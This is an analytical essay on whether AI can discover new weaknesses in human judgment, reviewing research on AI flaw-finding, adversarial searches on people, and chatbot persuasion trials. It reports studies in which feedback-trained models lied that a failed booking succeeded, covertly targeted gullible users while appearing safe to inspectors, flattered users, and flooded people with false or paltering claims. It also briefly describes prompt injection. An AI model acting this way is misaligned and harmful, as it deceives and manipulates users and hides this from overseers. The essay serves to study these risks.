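AI has recently increased the effort spent searching software for flaws far more than any earlier change did. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that an AI system from the company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 new flaws within a few months. In August 2025, Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of flaws in open-source projects.

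The number of software flaws being discovered rose sharply in 2026. On November 12, hiblick wrote that the software world was 42 days into "Black October", a wave of security flaws discovered by AI, and hoped it would end with thousands of easily found bugs fixed. Much of the affected code had been open to inspection for years. Rescorla had already noted in 2004 that some flaws in OpenSSH, a program for secure logins, came from the original source code and had survived audits by its own developers.

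Extending the old discovery curves would not have predicted this wave. Those curves measured how quickly people found flaws with the tools of the time, so they were a poor guide to how many a new kind of searcher would find, just as the crawl of shopping sites was a poor guide to designs in apps.

The wave does not show which of the two models is right. If most of the flaws were easy to find but people had lacked the time to look, AI may soon exhaust them, as the fixed-stock model predicts. If the finds continue as companies spend more on computing, something like square-root growth is more plausible. To tell which is happening, researchers would need monthly figures for new flaws found per dollar of computing in code that has not changed.

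There is a little evidence on rediscovery by AI. A July 2026 Hacker News forum discussion quotes an account of an OpenAI security tool examining dnsmasq, a small program that helps devices on a network find each other. The tool independently identified vulnerable code corresponding to four of six flaws that the program's developers later fixed. That rate is far higher than RAND's 5.7% a year, but RAND measured something different, the chance that outsiders would come across a secret flaw. The overlap could mean that AI searchers tend to find the same flaws, which would deplete the easy ones quickly, but six flaws in one program are a very small sample.

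A commenter in the same discussion thought it reflected well on OpenBSD's developers that only one bug was found. This is an anecdote, but it fits the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured. Careful searching by people may have left less for AI to find in OpenBSD than in programs that few people had examined.

AI has also introduced flaws that earlier software could not have. hiblick describes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. Even if AI finds every flaw in existing code, new kinds of systems can introduce more.

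### Where people differ from software

Some writers argue that human minds, like software, have zero-days. The software record is only a rough guide to whether a search for them would succeed. A programmer can make a thousand copies of a program, attack each one from the same starting point and see within seconds whether it crashed. Researchers can't reset a person after a failed attempt, and feedback from human subjects is slow and noisy. A dollar of computing therefore buys many more useful tests of software than of people, and a tenfold increase in computing might increase the effective search for human weaknesses much less than tenfold.

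A software exploit usually works on every copy of the same version, while a human exploit may work on only some people. At the hospital, even the most effective phishing email failed on more than two-thirds of the employees who received it. Researchers looking for human exploits therefore have to compare success rates across many people, and they can easily mistake a technique that works on one person in 500 for one that works on nobody.

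People are in one respect an easier target than software. Fixing a software flaw protects every updated copy, so attackers need another flaw. But phishing still works on people after decades of warnings and training, so a manipulator could succeed without finding any new exploits.

Human judgment, like the code of the OpenBSD operating system, is mostly old. In late 2005, 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged since 1998, and that old code contained most of the flaws found in the meantime. Centuries of swindling and decades of experiments should have uncovered many of the more obvious weaknesses in human judgment. Newer habits, such as following instructions from a computer or trusting a face on a video call, are like recently written code in that they have had much less scrutiny, and technology keeps adding to them.

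## Experiments in which algorithms search for human weaknesses

A search algorithm does not need to start from a promising idea, as psychologists and swindlers mostly do. It tries a message, picture or pattern of rewards on people, measures their responses, adjusts it in whichever direction worked better, and repeats. After enough rounds, it may find something that nobody would have proposed.

The response can be a click, a purchase, a mistake or anything else a computer can count. The algorithm keeps whatever raises the count, which could be a clearer explanation or a better trick, so someone then has to work out which it found.

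### A/B tests and bandit algorithms

Companies have run this kind of search longer, and on more people, than anyone else. In an *A/B test*, a website shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the version that does better. A century ago, mail-order advertisers compared versions of an advertisement in a similar way, by printing a different code on each version's coupon. Google ran its first A/B test in 2000, and by 2017 several large technology companies were each running more than 10,000 a year.

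A *bandit algorithm* automates part of the work by showing all versions equally often at first, then gradually showing the more successful ones more often. It still shows the others occasionally in case the early results were luck. People usually write the versions, but if software writes them too, the search can run without anyone having a theory of why a version works.

In December 2007 Barack Obama's presidential campaign tested 24 combinations of button text and a picture or video on about 310,000 visitors to its website. Every video did worse than every photograph, though the staff had favored a video. The best combination, a family photograph with a button labeled "Learn More", raised the sign-up rate from 8.3% to 11.6%. This was ordinary persuasion, but a company could use the same procedure to find the most confusing cancellation page.

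Such tests need a lot of people. If one version persuades 5% of visitors and another 6%, an experimenter needs roughly 8,000 people per version to detect the difference reliably, so comparing 100 versions would take about 800,000. A university laboratory may not test that many people in a decade, but a large website can have that many visitors in a day.

Companies rarely publish their results. A company that finds a more profitable design has no reason to tell its competitors, and it often doesn't know which weakness the design exploits, if any. Publishing can also backfire. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported that they had changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw for a week, to test whether the users' own posts would change. The report caused a large public outcry, even though the effect was tiny. The discovery curves therefore leave out what may be the biggest search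 for exploits ever made, except for the designs that outsiders notice and add to catalogues of dark patterns.

### A program that learned to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran a published search of this kind on tasks simple enough to follow step by step. They built a program, the *adversary*, whose job was to steer people toward particular choices. Training it directly on people would have taken too many trials and too much waiting, so they put a model of people in between:

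1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
3. They let the adversary practice on this network, and rewarded it whenever the network made the desired choice.
4. They tested the trained adversary on new people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling face showed when they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make people prefer one square, the target, while placing exactly 25 rewards on each in total. The network had learned from 484 earlier players. The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

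The adversary did this by placing rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. It first rewarded the target several times in a row until the player settled there. It then used up the other square's rewards without the player seeing them, and rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep the player from leaving. Some players tended to go back to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square right after each such try, when they had just switched back.

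These tactics were specific to how people learn. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained an adversary on a standard learning formula and ran it against the network that imitated people, the network chose the target only 58% of the time.

The second task tested self-control. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could only decide when the rare shapes appeared, and it did not see people's responses during the task. It had learned from the records of 770 people to put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

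The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round the player received 20 units of money and could send some of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The trustee received three times that amount and could send part of it back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The same method can also be used to make outcomes fairer. A version trained to make both sides' earnings equal left a smaller gap than the random trustee did.

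Two of these tactics are old. Casinos pay just often enough to keep people playing, and swindlers who run fake trading platforms show the victim a profit first. Placing rewards where the player won't see them might count as a new technique, but it hardly relies on a new weakness, since people can only learn from rewards they see. The stakes were tiny, with a base payment of 40 cents, so players had little reason to look for a pattern.

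### Automatically generated paradoxes

An optimizer that searches a model of people can find only the weaknesses that the model contains. In *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) calculated how to assign police patrols so that opportunistic criminals would misjudge where crime pays. Their model of the criminals was a formula from *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. They tested the calculation only in simulation.

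*Expected utility theory* says that a consistent person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices on which many people contradict this theory. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) automated the invention of such pairs, starting from people's actual choices.

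The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict which of two lotteries people would pick, using a public data set of more than a million decisions by 14,711 online workers. A search program then proposed pairs of choices, obtained the network's predictions for them, and fitted the theory being tested to those predictions as closely as possible. It kept changing the lotteries to make the fit worse. If no version of the theory could fit, the program had found an anomaly. A second program gradually altered a single choice until the network's prediction changed, even though nothing relevant had changed according to the theory.

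For lotteries with two possible prizes, the search produced 881 anomalies. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would pick the plainly worse of two lotteries, a mistake already common in the data. Another 36 extended an effect known since Allais. The remaining 92 fell into two groups that Mullainathan and Rambachan had not found in the literature.

An example of one of the new groups comes from a trial run on a simulated person who distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes. This cautious person chooses a certain $7.17 over a gamble with a 78% chance of $8.98 and a 22% chance of $6.71. Then the gamble gets worse, because the chance of $8.98 falls to 51%, and the safer option gets better, because it now pays $8.04 with a probability of 55% and $7.17 otherwise. The person has even more reason to avoid the gamble but switches to it, because the safer option has lost the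 special appeal of certainty.

Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 of the anomalies on four groups of 258 to 266 people, who could win real money. People's choices contradicted the theory 8.5% of the time for the kind of anomaly just described, and 7.2% of the time for a new kind with three prizes. Those rates are low, but experiments with real money find the Allais paradox in only about 14% to 16% of people. Tested individually, 48 of the 60 anomalies passed a strict statistical test. Carelessness could still explain much of this, because the results for most of the anomalies would look the same if people followed the theory but picked the wrong lottery by mistake 4% to 14% of the time.

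All 881 anomalies belonged to categories that the simulated decision-maker that followed prospect theory had also produced. The search therefore found new ways to make people contradict themselves, but apparently no weakness beyond the distorted sense of probability that Kahneman and Tversky had already described.

### Images that shift what people see

An optimizer can change the pixels in a photograph of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but an image-recognition network classifies it as a cat. Several teams have tested whether such changes also affect people.

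In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ten neural networks at once, some of which blurred the images roughly as the eye does. They changed each color value by up to 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They showed the altered images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then covered them with a flickering pattern. People made more mistakes than when the same changes were added upside down, so the mistakes were not caused only by lower image quality. With unlimited time, people generally recognized the original object.

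Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same data and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit. In their strictest experiment, they showed 389 people two copies of the same photograph. For example, both copies might show an omelet, with one altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and the researchers asked which looked more like a cat. When no color value changed by more than 2 steps, people chose the copy altered toward the named category 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85% of the time. Across all strengths up to 16 steps, the effect on people averaged about 6 percentage points.

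*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects from images altered using networks trained to resist small pixel changes. People saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers did not name the original animal. When the alterations were meant to make people see a particular animal, they named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The disruption was about as strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

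However, the changes to these images were much less subtle. If they were spread evenly over the picture, they would shift every color value by about 20 steps, ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used. An image altered that much may contain a faint frog, so reporting a frog would not be much of a mistake.

Results can also depend heavily on experimental design. In earlier studies, people seemed to agree with networks about what fooling images showed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and of possible answers. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. Such guesses are less likely to explain the 52%, because people picked different copies of the same photograph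 depending on the question.

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by answering incorrectly. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to look more or less trustworthy, but neither team tested it. So far, the experiments have shown only an effect on vision that might one day support an exploit.

### Language models trained on approval

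A language model can search over almost anything people can put into words. Developers often train a model by rewarding replies that people rate highly. If flattery or a lie gets a better rating than the truth, this training will make the model more likely to flatter or lie.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small open model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

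The model had been through safety training and behaved well at the start, but it picked up these habits within a few rounds. In another test, only 2% of the users were gullible and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave nearly everyone else suitable advice. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a gullible user.

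Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users, so this search could not have discovered a new one. They did show that a model can learn through training to find the few people who have a given weakness, without being instructed to look for them. This is easier for a chatbot than for a swindler, because the chatbot is already talking to all its users, while the swindler has to spend effort approaching people who turn out not to be gullible.

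Some evidence also comes from real people. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on feedback made its wrong answers more convincing. On questions about a long text, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points, although the model was no more accurate than before. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and that this had probably weakened an existing check on flattery.

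Later in 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales setting, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14%. The models learned old techniques, flattery and false advertising, only because they worked.

### How well simulated people replace real ones

Most of these searches used simulated people because tests on real ones are slow and noisy. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary in the game with two squares for up to 900,000 steps in each of 18 settings. If each step had needed one choice from a real person, and each person had made 100 choices, the training would have taken up to 162,000 people and, at 40 cents each, cost up to about $65,000. Few laboratories could recruit that many participants, but a large platform could easily reach them without paying them.

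Some searches would also be wrong to run on real people. No ethics committee would let researchers optimize a chatbot's advice by testing it on people with drug problems. These committees protect volunteers in university studies, but they do not stop criminals, or companies that never ask for approval.

Simulation removes these limits, but an optimizer may then find flaws in the simulation that real people don't have. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small language model to change the opinions of another language model by choosing what information to reveal. The trained model became much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other simulated listeners. The table compares this search with four others.

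| Search | Stand-in for people | Result on the stand-in | Result on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with two squares (Dezfouli and colleagues) | network trained on 484 players | 76% target choices | 70% target choices |
| Lottery anomalies (Mullainathan and Rambachan) | network trained on lottery choices | 60 predicted violations | 48 confirmed individually |
| Smallest image changes (Veerabadran and colleagues) | image-recognition network | 85% intended choices | 52% intended choices |
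| Training on approval (Williams and colleagues) | language models | lies and harmful advice | not tested |
| Training in persuasion (Cheng and You) | language model | larger changes of opinion | not tested |

The stand-ins were most reliable when they had learned from people doing the same task. Image-recognition networks learn from labeled photographs, without examples of human mistakes. A better stand-in can greatly increase the effect on people. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced ordinary networks with resistant ones, the effect rose from almost nothing to 90%.

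Dezfouli and colleagues point out that although their network learned from people doing the right task, it saw only ordinary play, so an adversary could push it into unfamiliar situations where its predictions are poor. They suggest searching on the model, testing the result on people, retraining the model on how those people responded, and repeating. People would then be needed only to correct the model, so the search would need far fewer human trials.

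Language models are the most flexible stand-ins for people, but their resemblance to people is the least certain. In one setting, Williams and colleagues had to switch to a stronger model because the first did not behave realistically enough. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations and judge whether their simulated listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. The readers generally thought so, but nobody tried to persuade the readers. Cheng and You also cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues, in which language models' ratings of the persuasiveness of arguments did not match people's ratings well.

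A language model is also trained on many descriptions of famous biases and can reproduce them. It is less likely to show a weakness that nobody has written about, unless that weakness has affected how people write.

### New weaknesses or new routes to old ones

So far, the published searches have mostly found new ways to exploit known weaknesses. The best candidate for a new weakness is people's sensitivity to faint pixel patterns, which no painter or printer could have exploited by hand. But this sensitivity is a feature of vision more than of judgment, attention or motivation, and nobody has yet used it to harm anyone.

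Most of the searches could have found little else. In each round of the game with two squares, the adversary could reward both squares, one of them or neither. The lottery programs could change only prizes and probabilities. Neither search could have found a weakness that involves grief, loneliness or loyalty. The language models had far more freedom, but they practiced on simulated users.

Researchers have also published little work of this kind. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) went through a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. The true number must be somewhat higher, since they counted no paper on human perception for 2023, when Gaziv and colleagues published one. Fan and colleagues also propose an attack that makes an AI adviser give bad advice once people have come to trust it. They tested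 it only in simulation, and it closely resembles what the greedy trustee did in the investment game.

Finding no new weaknesses after so little searching is weak evidence that none remain. Companies that run A/B tests have searched far more widely, and on real people. If an algorithm has already found a new weakness, it is most likely in their records as a design that raised sales for reasons nobody investigated.

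## Trials of conversational AI and the source of its advantage

Companies publish few of their A/B tests, but researchers have published large trials of chatbots that try to change people's minds. AI models are now more persuasive than human experts in short text conversations. If they did this by using a weakness nobody had used before, it would be the first clear case of AI finding a new exploit. But the evidence so far suggests that their advantage comes from writing far more than the experts do in the same time.

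### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with an analysis of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human persuader or a leading AI model, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control chat, and how much further AI moved them.

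| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

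The fourth experiment measured behavior. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, but the claim that the AI was three times as effective is less certain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that much can be learned about ordinary donations from gifts of less than a pound.

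### Holding AI to human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. The AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested in two ways whether these differences in length and speed explained the gap.

In a first attempt to make the humans more persuasive, 43 of the debaters practiced for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and they still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points.

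The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. People exchanged as many turns with the slowed AI as with the fast one, so shorter conversations do not explain the drop.

If the AI's advantage came from a secret trick that fits into a short message, it should still have won. The tie suggests that the advantage comes from throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers in a given time. Multiplying the averages gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the fast AI and about 280 for the coached debaters.

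People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell about half as much. The slowed AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is a correlation among 13 averages, so another factor that varies with the number of claims could be responsible.

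The coached debaters fit this explanation less well. They made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they persuaded partly by other means. Those means are hard to guess, because human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. In either case, the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim than the AI did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI had discovered a better technique.

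The researchers changed speed and length together in this test, so it is unclear which matters more. Shortening the messages would also have removed any new technique that needs several hundred words to work.

### When a flood of facts is an exploit

Supplying many facts may be ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the claims are true, the first two are what we want from a good adviser. The third is a weakness, because anyone can make a long list of bad arguments.

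The accuracy results suggest that people are at least vulnerable to deception in these conversations. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones did. Few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Debaters have long known that they can overwhelm an opponent by making more claims than the opponent has time to answer. In 1994 the American anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the "Gish gallop", after a creationist who used it. A chatbot that floods people with false claims is therefore using a known exploit, but it can produce claims faster than any human can.

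The experiments were also not designed to search for new techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by providing information, because this had been most effective at changing attitudes in earlier work. In that work, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, and elsewhere compared 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. According to Simon, models that used more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. In the donation experiment, the AI had instructions to explain what each gift would achieve. An AI told to use facts will naturally show its advantage there, so these trials can't show what it would have found if left to experiment.

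There is a little evidence on what further training adds. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. The texts came from GPT-4 or from versions of a small open model. GPT-4's texts worked no better than neutral ones, perhaps because it is an old model and readers could not reply to it. Training the small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with a version trained only on conspiracy websites. Then training it to prefer whichever of two arguments had moved earlier readers more, a simple search for what persuades people, produced no further gain.

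### What models do without instructions

A model might use persuasion techniques without being asked to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined 7,657 replies from five models in simulated conversations that began with questions from Reddit. Another model checked each reply against a list of 40 known persuasion techniques and labeled all but three replies as containing at least one.

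The techniques counted include ordinary ones such as logic and encouragement. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the models' replies, and framing in 34%. When the topic was mental health, the most common technique was encouragement. Of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained at least one technique. People appealed to logic much less often than the models did, appealed to fear and other negative emotions more often, and were the only ones to make threats.

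The audit found that the models mostly used techniques that are harmless when the facts are right. It could not identify new techniques because it sorted replies into 40 known ones. A model with a hidden aim might behave differently from the audited models, and one trial tested this on real people.

For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases and personal conflicts. One group talked with a neutral assistant, a second with an assistant that secretly favored a worse option, and a third with an assistant that had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics to choose from. The secret aim alone multiplied the odds that people rated the favored option above the best one by about five. If 20% of people made this mistake with the neutral assistant, about 57% would make it with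 the assistant that had only the secret aim.

Adding the psychological tactics brought no clear improvement. In the financial decisions, the odds rose by a factor of 8.0 with the tactics and 5.2 without them. In the emotional decisions, they rose by a factor of 5.7 with the tactics and 5.5 without. The model may already have learned the tactics in training, or they may add little. The trial, with fewer than 80 people per group on average, may also have been too small to detect a moderate gain. The stakes were imaginary, so people had little reason to be suspicious. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

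### Arguments for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that test Hugo Mercier's claim that people are hard to fool. In these experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

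| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. A fact-check found that about nine in ten of the theories people named were false. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

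The models didn't need to lie much to persuade people. Claude raised belief the most when arguing for a theory, though only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two-thirds but did not remove it. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call *paltering*. Paltering makes exploits hard to count. Salesmen and propagandists have always done it, and fact-checkers can do little about it because each claim is correct.

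Other results favor Mercier. The unrestricted GPT-4o moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims right away, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People also seemed cautious about spreading their new beliefs. After they heard arguments against a theory, the share who said they would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude argued for one, that share rose by only 9 points, which could be chance.

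Everyone in these experiments started out undecided and received the correction immediately. Someone who hears the arguments from a chatbot at home may never receive one. Still, the results can be explained without a new weakness in human cognition. People judged the case by the facts they were given and could not tell which ones were invented.

### Less arguing with a machine

The best candidate for a new weakness comes from experiments on how people behave toward a partner they believe is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking with a chatbot and others they were talking with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said.

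People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They seemed to see little point in trying to convince it. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many said it had no real opinions or its position was fixed in advance.

The evidence for the effect is fairly good, because only the label differed between the groups. It is less certain that people would hold back when the subject was their religion or savings. People don't argue with books or television advertisements either, but those can't adapt to a person's answers. Chatbots are the first partners that respond to everything people say and yet seem not worth arguing with, so nobody could have exploited this attitude before they existed. But the weakness is very old if it is described broadly as a reluctance to waste effort, which makes it a borderline case, like people's habit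 of following computer instructions.

This weakness may also fade. In the trials by Costello and colleagues, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. People who have seen a chatbot back down after a single objection may stop thinking of it as impossible to sway.

Differences in how much people argue may also explain part of the result at human speed. Slowing the AI made it seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. If people argue harder with a partner who seems human, part of the AI's lead may have disappeared for that reason rather than because it supplied fewer facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, instant replies give people less opportunity to think of objections. A trial could separate these explanations by telling everyone they are talking with an AI and varying only the length and speed of its messages.

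### Attachment and enjoyment

A chatbot can also influence people by becoming something like a friend. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of work, in which dozens of studies tested more than 80,000 people. The institute's main evidence on attachment is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

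In one trial, researchers adjusted an open model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. People said they felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew slightly faster with the warm versions. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health.

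Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern known from drugs and gambling, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) likens the same kind of result to addiction.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this claim than for others. Warmth clearly increased attachment, since people were randomly assigned to versions. On average, the warm versions raised sadness at parting by 6 points. Enjoyment of the warm versions fell only slightly, by about 3 points over the month. The gap in enjoyment between warm and cold versions also narrowed because people grew to like the cold ones more, which accounted for about half of the change. Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of the increase may be ordinary regret that the study was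 ending.

A recent review of 12 studies is also skeptical. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct addiction, though people do form bonds that matter to them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. The weakness is old, since readers have also grieved for characters in novels. But a character that answers each person individually is new, and a company can use the bond to keep people talking, as companion apps do when they try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

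AI can also harm people's social lives without exploiting anything. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help that AI would otherwise have given. Most had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the AI's friendly manner is unlikely to be the main cause.

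### Flattery and delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them. In August 2025 *The New York Times* described a Canadian man who spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing a supposed mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and the chatbot kept assuring him that it was. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would have been several hundred thousand people.

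This is the weakest evidence for any of the candidates. Psychosis and mania affect many people who never use a chatbot, so OpenAI's figure does not show how many cases ChatGPT caused or worsened. People who are becoming ill may also seek out chatbots because they can talk to them endlessly without tiring them. A direct experiment would be unethical because researchers would have to try to make people ill.

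The trials by Costello and colleagues offer some indirect support. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that supported their suspicion as more cooperative and better at arguing than the one that challenged it. Training on such ratings could therefore reward agreement with false beliefs, much as it rewarded flattery. But the participants were undecided members of the public, and a 12-point rise in belief after a single conversation is very different from a delusion.

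Even if the effect is real, its components predate chatbots. Courtiers flattered kings, and in 1877 French psychiatrists described delusions shared by two people. A chatbot differs from a human flatterer mainly because it is available at any hour and never loses patience, which is again a difference in throughput.

### A model that put pressure on a programmer

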